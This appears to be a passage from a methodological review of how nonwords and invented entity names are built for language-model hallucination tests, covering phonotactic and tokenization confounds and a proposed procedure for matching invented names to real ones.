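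A lexicon containing only bed, beg, gem and get, with one sound per letter, shows why the two versions can disagree. Half of the words begin with b, e always follows b, and d and m each follow e in one word out of four. Since d and m occur only at the ends of words, the two-sound model gives both the word "bed" and the nonword "bem" a probability of 1/2 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/8. The three-sound model instead uses the probability of each sound given the two before it. After "be", d occurs half of the time and m never does, so "bed" gets 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4 and "bem" gets 0, or slightly more if the model reserves some probability for new sequences.

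Something similar happened on a large scale in BabySLM:

| | Two-sound score | Three-sound score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the real word scored higher | 58.1% | 70.3% |
| Average advantage of the real word (log units) | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| Average advantage in standard deviations | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Ku and Pierrehumbert regard 58.1% as close to the expected figure, because real words tend to be better formed than nonwords. People remember and say likely sound sequences more easily, and over time they change awkward words into more typical ones. Wuggy controls two-sound statistics but not three-sound ones, where the gap was much wider. A model that had learned only which three-sound sequences are common could therefore get about 70% of the pairs right.

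A tester who compared only the averages might have missed this, because an advantage of 0.28 standard deviations is usually considered small. If the scores were normally distributed, a real word would outscore a nonword from another pair only about 58% of the time. Within pairs, the real word scored higher 70.3% of the time, because the two strings are alike in most other respects and the small advantage more often determines which one scores higher.

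The 70% figure also changes the interpretation of earlier results. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2025) lists scores that other researchers obtained on this task. A model that learned from speech got 56.8%, a version of GPT-2 got 70%, a small network that learned from transcribed sounds got 75.4%, and a GPT-2 that reads one character at a time got nearly 90%. The 75.4% score is only about five points above what a model could get from three-sound sequences, so it is weaker evidence of word knowledge than it seems when compared with the 50% chance level. The score near 90% requires some further information, which may be knowledge of words but could also include longer sequences.

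Matching three-sound sequences as well would still leave four-sound sequences uncontrolled. König and colleagues describe the same problem in spelling, where a string made entirely of legal letter pairs can contain an illegal longer sequence. Their check looks for letter sequences that occur in no real word, and it would accept "untable", even though "un-" does not attach to nouns.

An experimenter cannot remove every difference between nonwords and real words by matching them on longer sequences. A sequence that covers a whole string, including its start and end, occurs in the lexicon only if the string is a word, so every nonword differs from real words at some length. The experimenter can, however, keep the remaining difference small or arrange for it to favor the wrong answer.

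### Pairs in which form gives the wrong answer

Ku and Pierrehumbert did both in a new test. They first cleaned the list of real words, because the vocabulary of their training text included strings such as "https". This removed 47% of the candidates and left 43,947 English words.

To make nonwords, the researchers used a chain that chooses each letter based on the two before it. They set it to exaggerate common sequences, so that a letter twice as common as another in the same position becomes about ten times as likely. A program then converted each string to sounds, and the researchers discarded any string that matched the spelling or pronunciation of a word in the training text. They paired each real word with the nonword that had the same number of sounds and the closest three-sound score. The scores could differ by up to 2.0 log units, but the average difference was under 0.2. For example,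 "pencil" and "blaver" both score −18.7.

This produced 2,129 matched pairs. The other 2,000 pairs in the test are inverted, meaning the nonword looks more typical than the real word. These pairs combine real words from the bottom of the score range with nonwords from the top. For example, "gestalt" scores −39.9 and its partner "plation" scores −13.2, while "kinetic" scores −37.5 and its partner "noment" scores −13.3.

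Very typical strings are often real words. The pronunciation check removed 3,244 candidates for the inverted pairs, more than the 2,000 the researchers kept. Without that check, many of the "nonwords" would have sounded exactly like real words, and the test would have penalised models for recognising them.

The researchers trained eight small versions of BERT, a type of model that learns to fill in hidden pieces of text. Two learned from ordinary spelling and six from transcribed sounds, some with marks for pauses and intonation. To score a string, the researchers hid each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities that the model gave to the hidden tokens. A model got a pair right if the real word scored higher than the nonword.

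| Training text | Matched pairs, word is one token | Matched pairs, word is several tokens | Inverted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, 10 million words | 99% | 77% | 50% |
| Spelling, 100 million words | 98% | 81% | 50% |
| Sounds, 10 million words | 93–95% | 80–82% | 48–51% |
| Sounds, 100 million words | 98–99% | 80–81% | 40–44% |

Accuracy was 77% to 99% on matched pairs but 40% to 51% on inverted ones. Ku and Pierrehumbert conclude that this scoring method reflects how familiar a string's sounds are more than whether it is a word, and that earlier BabySLM results were partly an artefact.

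On the inverted pairs, a procedure that used only the phonotactic score would choose the nonword every time and get 0%. The models chose the real word in 40% to 51% of the pairs. This should not be read as guessing, because something other than sound sequences must have favoured the real word. Ku and Pierrehumbert suggest that the models had partly learned the words, and that the typical look of the nonwords cancelled this out. The inverted pairs are good evidence that form has a strong influence, but not that the models knew no words.

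The two kinds of pair may differ in more than their sound sequences. "Gestalt" and "kinetic" are unusual words, and the models were trained largely on conversation, film subtitles and speech to children. Ku and Pierrehumbert report no control for how often the words occurred in that text, so accuracy may have dropped partly because the models had barely seen some of them. The nonwords also resemble particular real words. "Noment" is one letter away from "moment", and "plation" ends like "nation" and "station". Inverted pairs with equally common real words, and with nonwords that have no close neighbours, would better isolate the effect of sound sequences.

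Among the models that learned from sounds, those trained on more text did worse on the inverted pairs. The researchers attribute this to the models having learned more precisely which sounds follow which. With 2,000 pairs, chance variation in the items can't explain a score of 40%. But the researchers trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much the scores would vary between training runs. The models trained on more text were also about twelve times larger, though even these had only 92 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), far fewer than the models people use today. All the results depend on one scoring method, and a probe trained on the same models' activations might have found knowledge of words that the probabilities did not show.

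Ku and Pierrehumbert matched the pairs on sound but not on spelling, so spelling can still give a nonword away. For example, "foppish" and "cenfse" both score −25.0 on sound, but "cenfse" looks far less English. The models that learned from spelling could have used this difference, though they did no better than the others on words of several tokens.

### Tokens as a clue

Ku and Pierrehumbert's models did best when the real word was a single token. They attribute this to tokenization, because almost any model gives a single-token word a high probability. A nonword of the same length usually takes several tokens, and each one lowers its total log probability. A model can therefore assign quite different probabilities to two strings with the same length and phonotactic score.

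Tokenization can also make a real word look less likely than its matched nonword. Bunzeck and Zarrieß tested models on 1,000 common and 1,000 rare English words, each paired with a Wuggy nonword, such as "sending" with "monding". They gave each model a single space as context and compared the surprisal (negative log-probability) of the two strings. Most of the models used subword tokens, as nearly all large language models do, and the others processed text one character at a time.

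| Models | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia family, subword | 67–88% | 63–82% or slightly higher |
| Small Llama models, subword | 71–84% | 58–69% |
| GPT-2, subword | 36% | 79% |
| Small Llama models, character | 98–99% | 83–93% |
| GPT-2, character | 99% | 97% |

The character models were nearly perfect on common words, while the best subword model reached 88%. Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that subword models struggle to tell words from nonwords without context. Scores were much higher when the strings appeared in suitable sentences, where even the smallest Pythia model rose from 67% to 91% on common words. But a suitable sentence also makes the real word easier to predict, which itself raises the score. When the researchers put the strings into unrelated sentences, the Pythia models got only 71% to 78% of the common words right.

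GPT-2's score of 36% is hard to explain as ignorance, because a model that knew no words should get about half of the pairs right, and GPT-2 did much better on rare words than on common ones. The scoring method may explain the result. Bunzeck and Zarrieß averaged the surprise over a string's tokens, whereas Ku and Pierrehumbert added up the log-probabilities. Suppose that a common word is one token with a log-probability of −9, and a nonword is three tokens with −9, −5 and −4, because the later pieces are easier to predict from the earlier ones. The nonword's total is −18 and its average is −6, so the same model would score the word higher if the researcher added the log-probabilities but the nonword higher if the researcher averaged them.

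The character models' high scores also call for some caution, because Bunzeck and Zarrieß's nonwords came from Wuggy, which did not control three-sound sequences in BabySLM and probably did not control three-letter sequences here. But if the BabySLM result carries over, such sequences would explain a score of about 70%, not 99%. The smallest character model also did much better on common words (98%) than on rare ones (83%), which suggests that a word's frequency in the training data matters.

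### Parts of nonwords that affect people but not models

Judging nonwords by eye, or with measures developed for human readers, assumes that a model responds to the same parts of a string as people do. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, tested this assumption for meaning in Italian, asking people to judge similarity in meaning rather than whether a string was a real word. In one experiment, 60 native speakers saw a real word such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism) and chose which of two nonwords, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", seemed closer to it in meaning. In the other, 60 other people saw a nonword such as "troganerio" and chose between two real words. Each experiment had 50 items.

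The researchers gave the same choices to five language models and to fastText, an older program that estimates a string's meaning from all its overlapping letter sequences. They measured how often each agreed with individual participants. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. People disagreed with each other so much that even a model that always made the most popular choice would have agreed with them only about 70% of the time.

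When choosing between two nonwords, fastText agreed with people 66% of the time and the language models between 49% and 59%. Only one of the ten combinations of model and prompt did significantly better than chance. It used Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian, and one such result in ten tests could easily be luck. When choosing between two real words, four of the models beat chance with at least one prompt, and the best agreed with people 60% of the time, about the same as fastText's 58%.

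FastText had an advantage because it was used to decide which option in each item was related to the target. Even so, its agreement with people shows that the letter sequences suggested a meaning to them. The models mostly failed to use these cues.

Chen and colleagues suggest that tokenization may be one reason. FastText uses every letter sequence in a string, but a language model receives the string split into tokens in only one way. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which preserves a real Italian ending that means "small". It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which means much in Italian. They suggest it may also matter that most of the models learned mainly from English. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better.

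These results suggest that strings matched for human readers may not be matched for a model. Two strings that look equally plausible to a person can split into very different tokens, and models with different tokenizers can receive different clues from the same pair. However, the results concern the meanings that nonwords suggest and do not show that models ignore form. Ku and Pierrehumbert's models were strongly affected by typical sound sequences.

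## How current tests invent entities and what gives the names away

Nonwords are single strings, but most entities have names of several words, and a name can look wrong even when every word is real. For example, few readers would take "Hama Battle of Fort", from a 2026 test, for the name of a battle. The clues in an invented name depend largely on how the tester made it.

### Swapping words between real names

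Bang and colleagues invent species and medicines by mixing the words of real names. For animals, plants and bacteria, they start from ITIS, a public database with more than 145,000 taxonomic records. A species name has two words, the genus and an epithet that identifies one species within it. They attach the epithet of one species to the genus of another to make a new name, such as "Penapis lusitanica". For medicines, they mix words from a list of 250,000 products to make names like "Trixide-H Tablet" and "Kiwiflam Berry Transpules". They discard any name already in the source list and keep 2,000 names each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines.

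The great advantage of swapping is that each word comes from a real name, so no single word should look invented. But the combination can reveal that a name is invented. Species names are supposed to follow the Latin rule that an adjective takes the gender of its noun. "Psychomyiella" is feminine, so an adjective after it should end in -a, but the invented animal name "Psychomyiella retortus" has a masculine ending. "Cheumatopsyche cingulatus" has the same fault. A random swap will often break the rule, whereas most real names obey it. The clue doesn't work for every name, because many epithets are not adjectives. For example, the epithet in the invented plant name "Koponeniella brandegeei" means "Brandegee's" and is correct after any genus.

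The meanings of the words can also clash. "Lusitanica" means "from Portugal", and a random swap could attach it to a genus that lives only in South America.

Some features of swapped names make them look more real. For example, one model replied that "Psychomyiella retortus" appears to be a species of caddisfly. The genus comes from a real name, so a model may have learned something true about it without having seen the species. The test still counts the reply as a hallucination, which is fair, but the familiar genus made the mistake more likely.

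Models accepted swapped names as real at very different rates depending on the kind of entity. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, accepted 22% of the invented medicines, 68% of the animals, 82% of the plants and 91% of the bacteria. Claude 3 Sonnet's rates rose in the same order, from 11% to 94%. The medicine names may look odder, or these models may be more careful about medicines. Mistral Nemo accepted 96% of the medicines and only 74% of the animals, so not every model is more careful about medicines.

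### Joining common patterns to rarer phrases

Jung and Gonen built a much larger set, with more than 60,000 invented items, and six widely used models gave information about 7% to 73% of them. A little over half of the items are technical terms. To make these, a program first blends pairs of real words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule", which become "entermolecule". It cuts the words at common prefixes and suffixes so that the join looks natural. It then replaces half of the words in a real term with real or blended words from a pool, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Blends like "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea" can be recognized as invented by their sound, just as nonwords can, but terms like "levamisole dermatitis" contain only real words.

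The other items are entities, mainly events. The program makes them in four steps:

1. It collects short word sequences from the real names in a category, such as historical events.
2. It treats the most frequent sequences of two or three words as patterns ("Battle for") and rarer words and sequences as content ("Wagner").
3. It attaches content to a pattern. If the pattern begins or ends with an article or preposition, the content goes there. Otherwise the program adds content on each side with a probability of 30%.
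4. It discards any name that occurs in a very large body of text.

This gives "Battle for Wagner", which sounds reasonable. But the program counts words without identifying where a phrase begins or ends. "Battle of Fort" is probably frequent because many battles took place at forts, such as the Battle of Fort Sumter. Since "Fort" is not a preposition, nothing in the program requires a name after it, and "Hama" can end up at the front. "Methods in Intelligent Human" is cut off in a similar way, presumably because "Intelligent Human" was the start of a longer phrase about humans and machines.

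Other names have an unusual word order or a strange meaning. "Ava Tropical depression" puts the storm's name first, where English normally puts it last, and capitalises "Tropical" but not "depression". The "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" is an unlikely event, and the "Polish Amarante municipal election" places a Portuguese town in Poland. Still, many of the names, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", have no obvious fault and would fool most people.

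Jung and Gonen asked two fluent English speakers to rate a sample of invented and rare real items from 1 to 5 for plausibility and specificity. A plausible name seemed realistic and well formed, and a specific one seemed to refer to something in particular, unlike "purple vegetable".

| | Invented | Rare real | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of terms | 3.89 | 3.50 | 0.13 |
| Specificity of terms | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.77 |
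| Plausibility of entities | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
| Specificity of entities | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.02 |

Jung and Gonen conclude that the invented entities are about as plausible as rare real ones but less specific. The evidence for equal plausibility is weak. The real entities scored 0.58 points higher, and there were only 12, so the comparison could easily have missed a genuine difference. For terms, the invented items scored higher, but the two raters hardly agreed on which terms were plausible (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

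The difference in specificity is better supported, because the gap is almost a full point and the raters agreed more (a kappa of 0.55). A vague name might be easier for a model to reject, because it looks like a phrase nobody would use as a title. Or it might lead a model to answer, since anyone can explain what "purple vegetable" means without knowing of a particular thing with that name.

### Asking a language model for names

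Bang and colleagues ask language models to brainstorm names for businesses, events and product brands. The prompt gives an innocent purpose, such as opening a bookstore or writing fiction about a country, and asks for a creative name "that does not already exist" but should "sound familiar". These two requests are hard to satisfy together. A Hong Kong bookstore called "Storyhouse" satisfies both, but a printer brand called "JetPrintIMIO" is new and does not sound very familiar.

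Using one model to make all the names skewed the results. Mistral Nemo accepted 75% of its own inventions, a lower rate than for names made by other models. A model has no memory of what it suggested in an earlier conversation, so something in the names must have made the difference. But models do not always find their own names easiest to reject. Names from Llama 3.1 405B were harder to reject than the others for both GPT-4o and Llama itself. Bang and colleagues therefore have two models propose names and a third combine them, and the three models take turns in these roles. This reduces the influence of any one model's habits, but it can't remove habits that all three share.

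All 13 models in the study accepted the brainstormed names less often than the swapped ones. GPT-4o accepted 19% of the brainstormed names and 66% of the swapped ones, while Claude 3 Haiku accepted 10% and 69%. The brainstormed names may look more invented, but the type of entity may also matter. A real small bookstore could easily be missing from a model's training data, whereas a species name sounds like an entry in a reference book. The two methods produced different kinds of entity, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

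The place given with each name also affected the results. Each business came with a city and each event with a country, and models accepted the most names when the place was one that books mention moderately often. Bang and colleagues suggest that a model has enough information about a famous place to detect that the entity is missing, and so little about an obscure place that it detects the gap in its information. Nobody tested this explanation, but the result shows that changing the place also changes the difficulty.

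### Names that models favour

Language models also tend to reuse the same names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. Without special instructions, an average model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters. Many models used "Elara" or "Elias" most often.

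The researchers measure this repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random share a name. If N is the number of characters and cᵢ is the number with name i, then:

chance of a shared name = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose a tester asks a model to invent 20 people and gets five called Elara, three called Kaelen and 12 with names that occur once. The chance that two people picked at random from this list share a name is (5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (20 × 19), or about 6.8%. The average in the stories was 7.3%. Anyone who knows which names models favour could pick out many of the invented people on such a list without knowing anything about the real ones.

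Banning a model's most frequent names made its names look less real. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names to avoid. The share of English names found in US birth-name records then fell from 52% to 20%, and the share of German names found in a Berlin register fell from 43% to 9%. The models also began repeating other names. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, called 78 of them "Zorvath" and 73 "Zephyrine". A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition.

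"Kaelen" is a name of this second kind. It became common under the researchers' own method, which asks the model for several sets of names and rejects those that have come up too often. The method cut the chance of a shared name to 0.4% and kept the share of registered names much closer to normal than the list of forbidden names did. But its most common unregistered names, such as "Elowen", "Eira" and "Kaelen", sound as if they come from fantasy novels.

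These were characters in stories, and a fabricated-entity test may ask about different things. But asking for a creative name that doesn't exist is much like banning familiar names, so a tester who does so can expect fantasy names and new favourites that the model overuses. The tester can check for repetition with the formula above.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) gave more detailed instructions for *MemoReason*, which replaced the names in 100 Wikipedia excerpts to test whether models reason less well about unfamiliar material. They asked a system based on Claude Opus 4.6 for names that were non-existent, pronounceable, of the right type and consistent with one another, so that an invented place matched the word for its inhabitants. They then checked the names with web searches and human reviewers. These names suit their purpose because the tested model reads a text about the invented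 entities and doesn't have to judge whether they are real. A fabricated-entity test needs more than pronounceable names, because a pronounceable name like "Karvistan" can still look invented.

### Writing names by hand

Galeone and colleagues wrote their own questions. Their main set has 50 questions about real entities and 50 about obviously invented ones, such as the countries "Norlandia" and "Talmeris", the substance "Pyrithanium" and the "Zumareth Protocol". Their harder set separates odd-sounding names like "Karvistan" from supposedly neutral ones like the "Treaty of Valmora".

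Deliberately varying how odd the names are is a good idea because it lets a tester see whether the form of a name changes the response. But the researchers sorted the names by judgement, acknowledge that other people might sort some of them differently, and did not report phonotactic scores or ratings for either group. "Valmora" is as much a made-up place name as "Karvistan", and a tester can measure whether it sounds more natural. Names like "Dr. Fenwick Hartley", another of their examples, are safer because both parts are ordinary English names.

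Handwritten sets are also small, so one team's habits can show throughout. "Zumareth" and "Zorbane" both begin with Z, which few English words do. In a category of ten names, two or three such coincidences are enough to help a classifier.

Galeone and colleagues found that invented names in the main set can often be identified from the first step of a model's computation. In that step, the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is the same whatever the surrounding text. An embedding's norm is its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The norm for the entity's token was typically lower for invented entities, and this alone classified 83% of the items correctly.

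At this stage the model has not yet combined the tokens of the name, so it cannot have retrieved anything about an entity whose name has more than one token. "Norlandia" begins with the token "Nor", which also begins many other words. For such names, the norm must reflect which tokens they contain. But when a whole name is a single token, as "Paris" is, its embedding could reflect the model's familiarity with the name. The 83% may therefore reflect some familiarity as well as a difference in tokens.

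### A graded series of bacterial names

Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, also vary how realistic the names look, but on a larger scale. They invented 200 bacteria using four recipes, with 50 names from each:

| Recipe | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Blue Apple |
| Two Latin words | Corpus magnum |
| Real genus, invented epithet | Escherichia phantasmus |
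| Invented genus, real epithet | Pseudobacterium coli |

The series ranges from names like "Crimson Horizon", which no biologist would accept, to names like "Luminaricella splendens", which look proper. Some names in between have meanings that strongly suggest they are fake. "Corpus magnum" means "large body", "phantasmus" suggests a phantom, and "Pseudobacterium" means "false bacterium". The prefix "pseudo-" would not be a reliable clue, though, because real genera such as *Pseudomonas* also have it.

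Different recipes for inventing names change more than how realistic the names look. "Escherichia phantasmus" looks more like a real bacterium than "Corpus magnum" does, but it also contains a real genus, *Escherichia*, that every large model has learned a lot about. If models claimed more knowledge of "Escherichia phantasmus", the cause could be the name's scientific look or the real information attached to the genus.

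The researchers asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each bacterium as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three question templates also let the model reply that it had no information. A model gets three points for that reply or for a refusal, two for "limited", one for "intermediate" and none for "extensive", and its score is the average. For example, a model that gave the no-information reply for 150 of the names and rated its knowledge as limited for 30, intermediate for 15 and extensive for five would score (450 + 60 + 15) / 200, or about 2.6.

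The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of their replies, and the weakest did so in about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a partial hallucination, the range is 0.5% to 92%. That second count is rather harsh, since one template had no option below "limited".

These ranges combine all four recipes, so they don't show whether realistic names led to more false claims. The near-zero rates do show that the best models rejected more than the obvious fakes, because a model that rejected only the English names would have claimed knowledge of the other 150, or 75%. But those rates could also come from a general tendency to disclaim knowledge of bacteria. To rule that out, a tester would need to know how often the same models disclaimed knowledge of real but obscure species. Münch and colleagues did ask about thousands of real bacteria, but they compared the models'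 claims with the number of Google results for each species, not with claims about matched invented species.

### How names split into tokens

Tokenizers split even some real first names while keeping others whole. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) give the example of "Emily", which can be a single token, and "Emilee", which splits into "Emi" and "lee". They checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against the tokenizers of 12 language models. Only 23,095 of the names, or about 5%, were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 were a single token in all 12. The number of single-token names per tokenizer ranged from about 5,000 for DeepSeek's to about 20,000 for Aya's.

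Common names and short names are more likely to be single tokens. In a statistical model of the more common names, an increase of one standard deviation in log frequency multiplied the odds of being a single token by 2.9, and the same increase in length roughly halved them. This is a risk for a fabricated-entity test because an invented first name has a frequency of zero and will usually split into several tokens, while the first names of famous people often will not.

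A tester can avoid this by giving invented people real first names, but the choice of names still matters. Among the more common names, 50% of mostly male names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 26% of mostly female names. The figure was 47% for names associated with non-Hispanic white people and 18% for names associated with non-Hispanic Black people. Differences remained after Nayeem and Rafiei accounted for frequency and length. So if the real people in a test are mostly male athletes and the invented ones are mostly women, the two groups' names will probably be split into tokens differently.

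Nayeem and Rafiei also found signs that models respond to such differences. They paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching them on frequency, length and the groups they are associated with. The models' internal predictions about the person, such as how promising a fellowship applicant seemed, still differed systematically between the two kinds of name. They don't conclude that tokenization was the cause, because they could not see how often each name occurred in the training data. They also tested only real names, so the study doesn't show that splitting a name makes a model more likely to refuse.

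### The surface cues and how to measure them

A surface cue distorts a test only if it differs between the real and invented items and the model responds to it. Most of the evidence covers only one of these conditions.

| Surface cue | Way to measure it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual sounds or spelling | Phonotactic score, from a model trained on real names of the same kind | Good evidence that letters help identify some invented names; effect on models known mainly from nonwords |
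| Tokens | Number of tokens in each tested model's tokenizer; embedding norm | Norms separate one handwritten set; effect of token count on refusals only suspected |
| Frequency of the parts | How often each word occurs in a large body of text | Frequency of the accompanying place affects acceptance; effect of the name's own parts only suspected |
| Parts that rarely occur together | Pointwise mutual information | Only suspected |
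| Word order and capitals | Share of real names with the same sequence of parts of speech and capitals | Visible in examples; effect on models only suspected |
| Low specificity | Ratings by people who don't know which names are real | Raters noticed a difference; effect on models only suspected |
| Broken naming customs | The field's naming rules, or an expert's judgement | Visible in examples; effect on models only suspected |
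| Favourite names | Chance that two items share a name | Strong in stories; only suspected in tests |
| Question wording | A classifier that sees the questions with the names removed | Signs of a difference in one handwritten set |

Spelling is the best-supported cue, since Brzezinka's classifier partly separated real from invented Polish names by their characters alone. The evidence that models respond to such cues comes mainly from Ku and Pierrehumbert's inverted pairs, which used nonwords rather than names.

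A name's phonotactic score depends on which words the scoring model was trained on. A model trained on an English dictionary would give "Karvistan" a low score because few dictionary words end in "-stan", while a model trained on country names, where that ending is common, would give it a higher one. The second score is more useful to a tester because the test compares Karvistan with real countries.

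Pointwise mutual information measures whether two words occur together more often than chance predicts:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Suppose that of 1,000 festival names, 100 contain "film", 20 contain "short" and 16 contain both. If the words occurred independently, only 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2 names would be expected to contain both. The actual number is eight times as high, so the PMI is log₂ 8 = 3. Names that a program assembles at random should have lower values. If two words never occur together, the formula gives minus infinity, so testers usually add a small amount to every count.

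Testers cannot completely remove this cue, because an invented name must be absent from the reference text to count as non-existent, while a real name normally appears there at least a few times. The words of an invented two-word name, such as "levamisole dermatitis", therefore never appear side by side in that text. Testers can only match invented and real names on looser measures, such as how often both words occur in the same document.

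Whether this should count as a surface cue is also debatable. A doctor might doubt that "levamisole dermatitis" exists because of what levamisole does. That is a sensible use of medical knowledge, but it relies on knowing about the parts of the name rather than noticing that the whole name is unfamiliar. A model that can do this might still invent facts about an obscure disease whose name makes sense.

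Question wording can reveal which entities are invented, but it is easy to overlook because it lies outside the name. Galeone and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations on questions about invented and real entities. This difference separated the two groups perfectly, but they concluded that it reflected differences in prompt structure. Using the same templates for both groups, as Jung and Gonen do when they compare invented concepts with real ones, largely avoids the problem.

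Testers who measure cues one at a time will miss any they haven't thought of. A name-only baseline covers many cues at once. It is a classifier that learns to tell real items from invented ones using only the names or questions, without seeing the tested model. Bang and colleagues, Jung and Gonen, Münch and colleagues, and Galeone and colleagues do not report one. The embedding norm comes closest, but it is computed from the tested model's own embeddings. Nobody has shown how many of the invented items in these four tests a reader could reject from the name alone.

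## Building a matched set of real and invented entities

The way psycholinguists match nonwords to words also suggests a procedure for matching invented names to real ones, including names of more than one word. Researchers have used most of its steps separately, mainly on single words, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on names.

### Choosing the real names

The tester first picks one type of entity, such as villages, beetles or competition medallists, because each type has its own naming customs. The best types have a registry that should list every member. The tester can draw real names from the registry and check invented ones against it, as Bang and colleagues did with species and medicines. Businesses are a poor choice because no list covers all of them.

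A complete registry also supplies entities that few models know. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* introduced NameRank, the share of a panel of 36 language models that can state a specific, correct fact about an entity. The researchers scored all 103 medallists of a 2009 Chinese programming contest, and 46 were unknown to every model. For the Sloan Research Fellowship, an early-career award for scientists, they had to sample from recipients listed in Wikidata. The average score was 0.78, which they treat as an upper bound because Wikidata leaves out less prominent recipients. A tester who drew scientists this way would have few obscure real entities to compare with the invented ones.

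The real names should cover several levels of fame. Jung and Gonen call a real concept rare if its name has at most 15 exact matches in a large corpus and common if it has at least 500. They wanted about as many common entities as invented ones, or roughly 100 per category, but found only 23 elections that qualified. This may be because writers rarely spell out an election's full name, in which case exact matches understate how well known elections are.

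Other measures of fame are also rough. Among lesser-known researchers, the citation-based h-index explained only 22% of the variation in NameRank. Wikipedia page views correlated with NameRank at 0.86 for athletes but 0.05 for these researchers. A tester can use these measures to choose real names at different levels of fame, but not to determine what a particular model knows.

### Making candidates

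The tester next invents several candidate names for each real one. Ku and Pierrehumbert generated five times as many nonwords as they needed for their matched pairs. A simple way to invent names is to recombine parts of real names of the same type. The tester can join the first word of one village's name to the second word of another's, or a given name to a surname from the same country and generation.

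A language model can also suggest candidates. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) asked one for names similar in background to the real ones, so a substitute for the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper should also sound Australian. But names with the same background can still differ in length, spelling and tokens, so the tester has to measure these too.

How the invented names are generated matters less if the selection is strict. Ku and Pierrehumbert used their generator only to propose nonwords and applied every control afterwards. A tester can therefore pool candidates from a program, a language model and human volunteers, which also makes it less likely that all the invented names will share patterns from one source.

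### Measuring the distance between names

The two names in a pair should have the same number of words and the same pattern of capitals. For features that vary more finely, the tester can combine the differences into a single distance:

d(r, c) = √[ (1/K) × Σ ((xₖ(r) − xₖ(c)) / sₖ)² ]

Here r is the real name, c is the candidate, K is the number of features, xₖ is a name's value on feature k, and sₖ is the standard deviation of that feature among real names of the same type. Dividing by sₖ puts letters, tokens and log-probabilities on the same scale. A distance of 0 means the names match on every feature, and a distance of 1 means they typically differ by one standard deviation.

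For example, the table compares Melbury Osmond, a village in Dorset, England, with three candidates on four features. All the numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that none of the candidates exists.

| Name | Letters | Phonotactic score per letter | Tokens | Log frequency of the rarer word | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbury Osmond (real) | 13 | −2.2 | 5 | 3.0 | |
| Melbury Bassett | 14 | −2.1 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.28 |
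| Compton Osmond | 13 | −2.1 | 3 | 4.2 | 1.27 |
| Velmery Thosk | 12 | −2.8 | 6 | 0.0 | 2.46 |
| Standard deviation among real villages | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | |

"Melbury Bassett" differs from the real name by 0.25 standard deviations in length and 0.5 in phonotactic score, and matches it on the other two features. Its distance is √[(0.25² + 0.5² + 0² + 0²) / 4], or 0.28. "Compton Osmond" may look just as natural to a reader, but it has two fewer tokens than the real name, and the rarer of its two words is much more common than the real name's. "Velmery Thosk" is far from the real name because its sounds are unusual and its words appear in no other text.

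If the tester rejects pairs with a distance above 0.5, only "Melbury Bassett" remains. When no candidate is close enough, dropping the real name is better than accepting a poor match.

A candidate can pass the distance limit despite a large difference on one feature. For example, a candidate that matches exactly on three features and differs by one standard deviation on the fourth has a distance of √(1/4) = 0.5, which just passes. A separate limit for each feature prevents this.

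Two names can also have the same total phonotactic score even though their unlikely letter sequences fall in different places. Van Rijn and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the log-probabilities of letter sequences position by position and averaging the absolute differences. For example, a string with log-probabilities of −1, −1 and −4 and a string with −4, −1 and −1 both total −6, but their average difference by position is (3 + 0 + 3) / 3, or 2. Matching on this measure would avoid pairing a name that has an odd beginning with one that has an odd ending.

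Van Rijn and colleagues pair the two closest items first, then the next two closest, and so on. This is simple, but the last real names must be paired with whatever items remain, which can produce poor matches. An algorithm that minimises the total distance over all pairs can avoid some of these.

Nobody has established how much weight each feature should get. Equal weights are a reasonable start, with tighter limits on any feature known to affect the tested model.

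### Balancing the two groups

Closely matched pairs can still differ consistently in one direction. If every invented village name had one more letter than its real partner, anyone could pick out the real village by choosing the shorter name. The tester should therefore check how often the real name has the higher value on each feature. Excluding ties, this should happen in about half the pairs, and the real and invented names should also have similar averages and spreads.

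Suppose the real name has the higher phonotactic score in 70 of 100 pairs. For some of these pairs, the tester can switch to the second-closest candidate if it scores higher than the real name and is still within the limit. Those pairs become slightly less closely matched, but across the whole group the score no longer predicts which name is real.

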